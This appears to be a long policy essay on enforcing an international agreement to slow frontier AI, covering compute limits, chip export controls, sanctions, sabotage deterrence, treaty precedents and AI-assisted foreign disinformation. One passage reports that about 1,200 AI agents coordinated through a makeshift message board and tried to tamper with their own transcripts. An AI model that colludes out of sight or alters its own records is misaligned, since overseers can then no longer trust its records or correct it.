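Scher has most faith in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. He would pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He prefers to monitor declared organisations with automated checks that alert a person only when they find something suspicious.

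He is uncertain how easy verification would be, and considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. But he expects legal bans to deter most people, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If the pace of progress varies with the square root of effort, because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, progress would continue at 10–32% of its old pace. If required compute had been falling threefold a year before the ban, the hundredfold fall would then take 13 to 42 years instead of four. Restrictions could thus be useful even if they missed many small projects, as long as they didn't miss the best one.

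### Whether ideas need large experiments

A limit on compute would also restrain research, but only where useful ideas need large experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed on no more than eight H100s. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could do in less than two hours.

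These figures omit failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scales. The compute used to develop new innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the median innovation that required significant computation would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, as much as the largest training run the draft would allow.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by a University of Chicago team that included Henry Josephson, found that the most valuable advances tend to depend on large amounts of compute. Three improvements that worked at every scale made training a small model about 3.5 times as efficient. Josephson estimates the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times, but only at large scale. A commenter on his post, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, objected that researchers first found the transformer and the other two largest advances in experiments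 that would take roughly an hour on one H100. Small experiments can therefore show the promise of an idea that is most valuable at large scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They found that the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew from about 8 times to 29 times as they trained better models. Most other changes helped by less than a factor of two. They extrapolated that the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the figures for large models are uncertain.

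This result is encouraging for a training threshold. The threefold yearly gain comes from a period when developers were also using more compute every year. If much of the gain depended on that growth, capping training at 10²⁴ FLOP would slow the progress that makes the threshold less effective.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for the same effect in company spending by estimating how easily research staff could replace compute at four AI companies. An elasticity of substitution above 1 means that more staff can make up for scarce compute, while a value near 0 means they cannot. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. Both estimates are uncertain because the study had only 27 data points and assumed that every company's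 research compute was always a third of its training compute.

Work from 2026 has not settled whether compute for experiments limits AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it among the possible bottlenecks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed, because nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow with frontier models. Epoch AI finds that final training runs are a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. It also points out that followers can skip many experiments by learning from the leaders what works.

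Inspectors therefore have little chance of finding every new idea, but a better chance of catching people who test or use one at scale. Scher's proposal to check training code on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods relies on this. A secret project could still invent a method, but it would have to train its model on the chips it had hidden.

### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and whistleblowers become less useful as people do less of the work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of its research and development in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. A state could then run a large secret project with a small, carefully chosen staff.

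Automated researchers need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. According to an estimate in the reply to Josephson, cutting compute to a fifth would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 if humans did the research, but by a factor of 3.5 if AI did all of it. Compute limits would therefore restrain automated research more than human research, as long as inspectors knew where the chips were.

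AI systems can also leave a much fuller record than people do. Inspectors could search the systems' prompts, reasoning and code for forbidden work, and constantly monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists. But the records must be kept where the AI can't alter them. Chan and colleagues note that in the Hugging Face breach, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

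Chan and colleagues would have companies report how much research they automate and how fast their algorithms improve. Governments could also place auditors inside companies and prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. These measures would work best for developers that governments already know about.

Copies of a capable model are a greater danger. Training a frontier model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that a cluster of just a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models, about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive, and no country could prove that it had deleted every copy. Once copies of a model that could do AI research by itself had spread, inspectors would have to look for very small clusters. Restricting research is therefore much easier before such models exist, and by late 2026 companies were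 well on the way to building them.

### Asilomar and the edited babies

Biologists have restrained their own research before. In mid-1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Scientists feared accidentally creating cancer-causing agents, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under safety guidelines, but they still ruled out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

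The pause in recombinant DNA research held, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Grace notes in her case study that the technology was only a few years old. Few laboratories could do the work, the pause lasted months, and scientists expected to resume. The US National Institutes of Health soon made safety rules a condition of its grants. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports a consensus that the meeting succeeded only because its organisers kept to questions of safety.

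Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the pause, but this commercial interest didn't prevent agreement. Asilomar is still weak evidence that rival states would show restraint, because in the same decade the Soviet Union began a secret biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering. The historian Luis Campos calls Asilomar a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many different ways (Michigan Public, 2025).

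Restraint on editing human embryos failed more publicly. In 2015, scientists at an international summit declared it irresponsible to create babies with heritable edits until safety was established and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered a gene in twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried no specific criminal penalty. Several American scientists had known of his plans but did not warn the public.

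The world learned of the births only after a journalist found He Jiankui's clinical trial documents and He then sought publicity. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. The case shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers who lack protected channels or a clear duty to report. It also shows that restraint can survive one breach, since He's announcement brought condemnation and did not start a race to copy him. AI is a harder case because a government might gain power from a successful breach and protect the researcher.

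### Freedom, speech and emigration

Scher acknowledges that restricting research could delay medicines and other benefits, and that officials could use the rules to suppress legitimate work or political opponents. Narrow definitions, exemptions for specific applications and automated checks that reveal only violations would reduce both risks. These safeguards would be weakest in authoritarian countries, where researchers could not easily challenge an official's decision in court.

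American law offers an uncertain precedent for restricting speech. Since 1946, information about nuclear weapons design has been secret by default, even if a private citizen produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also treated encryption as a munition until 1996, but the encryption program PGP began spreading around the world in 1991. An agreement could focus on restricting funding, employment and large experiments, which would raise fewer free-speech problems than restricting publication but do less to stop ideas from crossing borders.

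Researchers might also move to countries that refuse inspections. Governments could give them reasons to stay, as the International Science and Technology Center did from 1994 by supporting peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists. Emigrants would still need chips to test their ideas at scale, and the sudden departure of several leading researchers would alert intelligence agencies. But if the new host had enough compute, inspectors would learn little about the emigrants' new work by questioning the colleagues they left behind.

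## Dealing with cheats and countries that stay out

After finding a breach, other countries must be able to halt the work, impose penalties that make it not worth continuing, or stay ahead of it. How hard that is depends on who is responsible. China could go on training advanced models without anyone's permission. Most other countries would need chips from countries likely to be in the agreement, and a criminal gang would mostly rely on models that others had released.

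### Who might carry on, and what they could build

A party that breaks the agreement may already have everything it needs to start training. If it began training openly, 100,000 H100s running at the speed assumed in the MIRI draft could match Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute in about eight days, before any economic penalty could work. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, accept this risk. If governments scrapped existing chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose the AI services they use now. The draft leaves the chips in place and relies on inspectors and on governments that are willing to act quickly.

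A country that never joins would have to catch up with the countries that paused. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too and nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next country would probably need a couple of years. China is therefore the only country whose refusal to join could defeat an agreement within months.

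Private groups can do much less. A successful ransomware gang could afford 16 H100s, the most that could stay undeclared under the MIRI draft, and could use them to reach the draft's limit on post-training in about 73 days. That is plenty of computing to adapt an open-weight model to a criminal purpose, but far too little to train a frontier model from scratch. Police in the host country could seize the chips if they found them. If the host government protects the gang, other countries have to pressure that government instead.

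### Lost benefits and chip controls

The mildest penalty is to withhold the agreement's benefits. Scher and colleagues propose giving members security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Withholding these would matter to a country without large data centres of its own, but hardly at all to the United States or China.

A stronger agreement would give each party a digital key to the others' AI data centres, so that any of them could stop the chips by withholding its key. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, hopes for such a system but assumes it won't exist. Without it, he thinks, the great powers would keep to an agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

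Denying chips to outsiders is more practical, because the United States already does it. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, though its policy has changed direction repeatedly since. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026).

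In November 2026 it tightened the rules again. Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in data centres outside China, so they could use chips that they weren't allowed to import. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said its new rule would stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

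- Sellers need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Data centres that already provide this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.
- Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.
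- Chinese chip designers will find it harder to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (about 760 H100s), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. At the MIRI draft's rate, that many chips could reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The rule could therefore hamper a company that wants to rent tens of thousands of chips, but it could not enforce a training threshold as low as MIRI's.

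Trump said on 20 November that only older chips should go to China and that he wouldn't mind if none did, according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026). He was negotiating a broad trade deal with China at the time, so the controls could change again.

### Smuggling and Chinese chips

A recent case shows how enforcement can fail even when officials have a suspect. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation for supplying American AI computing to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American controls, cites reports that the Commerce Department let a proposal to blacklist the company stall for months while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed it to act. The department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to its blacklist on 23 November, after the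 delay became a public scandal. A criminal investigation continues, according to the episode notes for Rational Security's *The “Alfred Hitchcock’s The Bird Dogs” Edition*, a Lawfare podcast.

Politics caused this failure more than poor detection did. The same could happen under an international agreement whenever a government found that one of its trading partners or biggest companies was involved.

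China's own chip industry may matter more than smuggling in the long run. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, reports that China's new immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, are not yet ready for production. He adds that American and allied companies are speeding up China's progress by still servicing its equipment, and that Washington could respond under existing rules.

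Rhodium Group compares two scenarios. In one, the US government takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces strict limits on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies.

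| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner. If he was right, and Chinese production grew fast under strict controls but slowly under looser ones, the ratio would be 5 in 2030 under either policy, although strict controls would have held China back more before then.

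There is good reason to doubt that American policy affects Chinese production so much. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that China's drive to replace foreign chips long predates the controls. Beijing has also signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill the gaps. If China will build its own industry whatever Washington does, selling it chips mainly gives it more computing power in the meantime.

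### Whether the controls slowed China's models

Estimates of how much the chip controls have delayed Chinese models are rough, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips. Chinese models are three to ten months behind American ones, depending on the test. Unless Chinese developers would otherwise have taken the lead, the controls have delayed them by at most that much.

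Chinese developers lag by much less than their shortage of chips would suggest. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a developer with a sixth of its rival's compute would need about 20 months of improvements to match the rival's current model. Chinese developers have evidently made up at least half of that gap by copying, finding more efficient methods, or concentrating their chips on a few projects. The controls did not cause the whole shortage, since American companies would probably have spent more on chips anyway.

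Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027, which by the same calculation would add seven or eight months to the lag. The method overstates the present lag at least twofold, so three or four months seems more likely. The effect could grow as AI systems take over research, because those systems also need chips to run.

A gain of a few months matters little to a country that wants permanent supremacy, but it helps one that wants time to make its models safe. Rhodium reports that Anthropic and others want strict controls for this reason, arguing that the United States can risk pacing its own development only if China slows down at the same time. Controls would therefore do part of what a treaty would do, without China's consent.

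### Sanctions and trade pressure

Under the MIRI draft, members would use export controls mainly against countries that stay out. If a country or group were found to be working towards superintelligence, members would move on to diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans.

Sanctions have a poor record against governments determined to get a weapon. The UN Security Council imposed them on North Korea after its first nuclear test, in 2006, and North Korea had carried out five more by 2017. Sanctions work better on countries that depend on foreign trade and have less at stake, as is probably true of most countries that might host a small AI industry. Sanctions against the United States or China would also do great harm to the countries that imposed them.

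Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib want to use economic pressure earlier, to get China to sign. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must be prepared to threaten "trade throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

Penalizing countries that refuse to sign has an advantage over punishing cheats because it needs no detection. A refusal is public, so the penalty is certain. But the threat gives China a reason to sign only if signing would remove the penalty. The United States already restricts chip sales to China and has not offered to lift those restrictions in return for slower AI development. If Chinese leaders expect the restrictions to continue whatever they do, they have little to gain by agreeing.

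Washington could offer to sell China chips for data centres that international inspectors monitor. That would give China more computing power for permitted uses while making it harder to use the chips for a forbidden training run. It would also reduce the American lead, which is presumably part of what China would demand.

China could retaliate against throttling, too. Rhodium thinks that fear of retaliation, along with the changing influence of technology executives in the White House, will probably keep Washington from committing fully to either strict controls or a transactional approach. China would not give up much in response to a threat that the United States might abandon after a few weeks of retaliation.

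### Sabotage and force

Countries could also damage a rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no country would try to gain a decisive advantage through AI because it would know that its rivals could sabotage the project, for instance with cyberattacks. The three say they are analysing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not calling for attacks, and they suggest ways to make it stable.

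MAIM requires no treaty and very little trust, but each country must be able to see what its rivals are doing and stop it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that both conditions will last. Training runs on thousands of chips are visible and vulnerable now, but future methods might not be. Security at AI companies would also have to be good enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing models, yet weak enough for rival states to get in. Barnett and Scher expect deterrence by sabotage to slow AI development, but rate its risk of war as high.

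*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers believe in it. A leader who has not understood the threat may cross a line unknowingly. Better hardware and algorithms would also make such deterrence temporary. Deterrence could even make AI itself more dangerous, because each country would want systems that strongly favour their owner and police its rivals. But the paper notes that an unrestrained race also risks escalation, so the danger of war is not by itself a reason to prefer racing.

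Past attacks on nuclear programmes have mostly delayed them. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq expanded a secret enrichment programme. Delay might be enough for an agreement meant to gain a year or two. But an AI developer can keep copies of its models and code elsewhere, so destroying a data centre would set back training without erasing the developer's earlier progress.

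As the most severe response, the MIRI draft would let members use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a dangerous project. Scher has said this could include destroying infrastructure. Even a country that had formally withdrawn would still face what the draft calls "Protective Actions". Such threats might be credible against a small state with one large data centre, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and would each have a veto on the draft's executive council. If either of them cheated, the other's most realistic response would be to resume its own development.

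### What three earlier treaties did about outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave countries a commercial reason to join. From 1990, its parties had to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from countries outside it, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. A country that stayed out could still trade if it showed it was meeting the targets anyway. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators that used CFCs, joined in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations did. A fund paid for by richer countries helped poorer ones switch to substitutes.

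An AI agreement could use chips in the same way, by allowing only countries that accepted the limits to buy them. This would work for most of the world because few companies can make advanced chips, but it would work less well on China as its own production grew.

Other features of the Montreal Protocol are harder to copy. Manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, but no harmless substitute exists for a more capable AI model. The commercial stakes were also smaller. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC industry was. He puts the CFC market of the time at about $10 billion and Nvidia's stock-market value at $4 trillion, though annual sales and share values aren't directly comparable. Cheating on CFCs could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained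 rise in emissions of one banned CFC, which others traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again. A forbidden training run would be harder to detect from abroad, unless it was large enough to show up in electricity use.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s, but learned the extent of its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement would face the same problem as those in Iraq if they could visit only registered data centres.

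India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main nuclear suppliers responded by coordinating their export rules. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended that withdrawal, and left in 2003.

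Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty was not the only reason they spread so slowly, but it seems to have helped. One breach of an AI agreement could undo much more of it than one breach of the NPT, because a country that trains a powerful model can publish the weights for everybody else to use. North Korea also needed more than three years after its withdrawal to test a weapon, while a large AI power could finish a forbidden training run in days.

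The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 with detailed information, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

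The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for research limits. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet ran for about 15 years before an insider exposed its full scale. The estimate that a project with 199 staff would have an 86% chance of producing a whistleblower looks very optimistic for a secretive state. AI inspectors would have better physical evidence, because large numbers of chips need far more electricity than a biological laboratory does. They might still face the objection that defeated biological weapons inspections in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol partly because it might expose companies' confidential information.

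Scher notes two further differences from all these treaties. Private companies develop most advanced AI, while governments own the world's nuclear weapons. And a superintelligence that nobody can control would also endanger the country that built it, so a government that believed this would have less reason to cheat, though few appear to believe it now.

### How long the limits would last and how a country could leave

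Governments are more likely to accept limits if they know when the limits will end. Finke reviewed eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most only explain how a single country may leave.

Finke recommends an initial term of five years for an agreement that caps training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, which would have to cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke took the idea of settling details later from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study ozone loss before they agreed on cuts. Because AI moves much faster than ozone loss, he would apply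 the cap from the start and postpone only the decision on how to raise it.

The obvious alternatives for deciding when to lift the limits all have drawbacks. A panel of experts could decide when AI was safe enough, but governments might disagree with its view of the risks. The parties could wait for a period without AI accidents, but a lack of accidents under the limits would not show that removing them was safe, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident on purpose. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers might prepare for it by buying chips and designing training runs to start as soon as the limits end.

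Scher and colleagues want the limits to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting the limits include a years-long record of solving AI safety problems and a single AI project under global monitoring.

Finke would let a country withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The event he has in mind is a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to train a model at the cap and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so the parties would have just enough time to leave and stay ahead. If no such country existed, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

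The four-month notice period works better in that case than against a party that wants to race. A country that already has the chips would not need to build anything, so it could prepare during those four months and begin training the day it left, though the other parties would have the same time to prepare. Notice periods in earlier treaties ranged from three months, for the Biological Weapons Convention, to two years, for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of warships. A longer notice period would give negotiators more time to save an agreement, but a government that feared being trapped might cheat instead of giving notice.

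Giving countries a legal way to leave a treaty doesn't prevent disputes. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lawfully in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. Many countries do not recognise North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, before the treaty expired.

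### When partial compliance is enough

An agreement to slow frontier development would need to bind the United States and China and control the supply of chips to everyone else. It would not have to police everyone, which the objection's second premise correctly says is impossible. The third premise, that outsiders would advance unimpeded, would then be wrong for most countries, because they would have fewer chips and fewer new models to copy. They would probably need years to reach the point where the leaders had slowed down.

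The outcome is much less certain if China stays out. In the earlier illustration, a follower overtook the slowed leader if it made most of its own discoveries, but not if it mostly copied. Effective chip controls would hold back a follower's own research, so they could determine whether China overtakes a slowed United States. The controls would have to cover rented and smuggled chips, and American companies would have to prevent distillation of their models.

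An American slowdown would give China the lead if the United States kept supplying China with computing power, if Chinese factories soon replaced the supply the United States withheld, or if the United States stopped AI development completely for longer than its lead over China. The risk is smallest if the slowdown is short and the United States still advances faster than its rivals could on their own.

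The stricter an agreement's limit, the less cheating it can survive. A thousand hidden H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in 12 days. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same chips would need more than three years, and their owner would probably need to hide tens of thousands of chips to gain anything. But a looser limit slows development less.

A lead also provides some protection against cheating. If the United States is seven months ahead and stops, a rival that secretly continues at its old speed for six months will still be slightly behind when inspectors catch it. China would not have that lead, so it would have more to fear from undetected American cheating and more reason to insist on effective inspections.

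## Which AI models foreign disinformation operations use

The objection's fourth premise is that foreign disinformation depends on further advances in AI. If it does, operators should be seeking out the newest models and getting clearly better results from them. But in most of the operations that investigators have exposed, operators used ordinary chatbots or small downloaded models for routine writing, and had more trouble finding readers than producing text.

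### Four things a propagandist needs

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, the report that came out of the 2021 workshop on language models and propaganda, divide an AI-assisted influence operation into four stages:

1. Someone builds a model that can write realistic text.
2. The operator gets reliable access to it.
3. The operator spreads the text, through fake accounts, websites or friendly media.
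4. The audience believes it.

An operation needs all four stages, so the hardest one limits what it can achieve. Slowing frontier development would directly affect the first stage. It would hold propagandists back only if model quality limits them now, or if better models would also help them find or persuade an audience.

Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make propaganda cheaper and easier to tailor. It would also be harder to discover, because investigators often find campaigns by searching for text pasted in many places. They suggested that a propagandist might do well enough by adapting a smaller, less capable model, but called their task "inherently speculative" because both AI and influence operations were changing quickly.

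### One site before and after it adopted AI

The most careful study of a real operation concerns DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. The site had made-up journalists and helped spread more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one claiming that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

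For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected the site's articles before the exposure and analysed the 22,889 that it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day on, they had an OpenAI model rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The change was easy to date because the wording stopped matching anything else online and the operators published some of the model's notes by mistake. Some notes showed that the operators had told the model to favour Republicans or to be cynical about NATO. Others contained importance scores for the source articles, which the operators presumably used to choose what to publish.

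The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. To avoid exaggerating the effect, the researchers compared the AI period with the site's busier months and left out a lull just before the switch.

The range of subjects seems to have widened too. Wack and colleagues sorted the text into 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the article devoted to each topic. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures how much each article mixes topics, which is not quite the same as how many topics the site covers. The change of sources is better evidence of breadth. So is a separate test in which a classifier scored articles from June and October by subject. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83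 for crime, and discussion of the wars in Ukraine and Israel did not account for the increases.

The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

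So with the model, the operators produced more text that was about as persuasive as before. The researchers acknowledge that other things at the site may have changed at the same time, and they measured its output but not its readership. They think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look real while it spread its invented stories.

One of the published notes gave the model's name as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, but in September 2023 OpenAI sold nothing more powerful than GPT-4. The pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023 would have covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, so it would not have stopped DC Weekly from using the model. The pause would also have ended at about the time DC Weekly adopted AI.

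### From a rented model to a downloaded one

DC Weekly belonged to a network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. The company's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes to the network more than 300 new websites created in under nine months, most of them aimed at France, Germany and the United States. The company believes John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer living in Moscow, runs the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

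By then, CopyCop had probably stopped renting models from Western companies. Recorded Future thinks it runs uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, which the GRU reportedly helped to pay for. The evidence for the change is good. Dougan told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to retrain an uncensored Llama model on. A French television crew later filmed one of his scripts, which used software for running models locally. Recorded Future guessed the exact version by picking the two most popular uncensored models that fitted the description.

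Both candidates have 8 billion parameters, so either can run on one good gaming graphics card. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The MIRI draft treaty, a very strict proposal, would ban only training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could still train such a model with approval.

Independence had a drawback for CopyCop, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. Some of the network's sites published messages from the model about not understanding the request. Dougan said there were "no very good models" for amplifying Russian news. This gives some support to the fourth premise, since it shows an operator who wants a better model. But his complaint was about Western bias, which he hoped to fix by post-training. He also has far stronger open-weight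 models to choose from now than in January 2025.

Recorded Future rates the network's impact as significant and says its targeted stories regularly attract many real users. Sympathetic influencers spread these stories, which typically rely on forged documents, fake whistleblowers and deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio). The mass-produced articles have much less impact. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, six had carried one of the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media, while the other 29 only republished rewritten news. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* found the same pattern in 2024, when the new AI-written articles received little or no amplification and people probably wrote the targeted ones.

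Distribution therefore limits CopyCop more than writing does. Deepfakes are a partial exception because their quality depends on the available video and voice models, and Recorded Future noticed the network's production values improving.

### The GoLaxy documents

In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that works closely with the government. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that the documents indicate GoLaxy mined social media profiles and used tools including DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model to create fake personas that adapt their messages to their audience. The company had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders.

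GoLaxy denies the claims. The documents were not public when Axios reported on them, and Axios could not verify them. A profile of a politician does not prove that there was an operation against that politician.

GoLaxy allegedly used its personas against opponents of Hong Kong's national security law in 2020 and before Taiwan's election in January 2024. DeepSeek didn't release its R1 reasoning model until January 2025, so if those campaigns took place, GoLaxy must have used something older. The reported documents also don't show how many people saw the personas' posts or believed them. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, still thinks the danger is growing fast, because generative AI makes it much easier for China to produce believable content, which its operations abroad have often lacked.

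### What AI companies catch

Companies that rent out models can watch for propagandists among their customers. OpenAI has published the most detailed accounts, and three of its cases from August and October 2026 show that its models may be involved in only a small part of an operation.

| Operation | What ChatGPT did | What the operators did in other ways | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian: International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank | Wrote social media posts and replies; made logos for Telegram channels | Filled a website with articles, most of them copied | Few views for typical posts; Telegram channels with about 10,000–20,000 followers each |
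| Russian: Social Research Center, a front organisation in Latin America | Wrote internal reports, fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings | Recruited local staff who did much of the published research | Some false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials |
| Iranian: seven fake journalists | Improved articles; wrote pitches to editors, internal reports and batches of comments | Placed articles with real publications | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers; little response to the comments |

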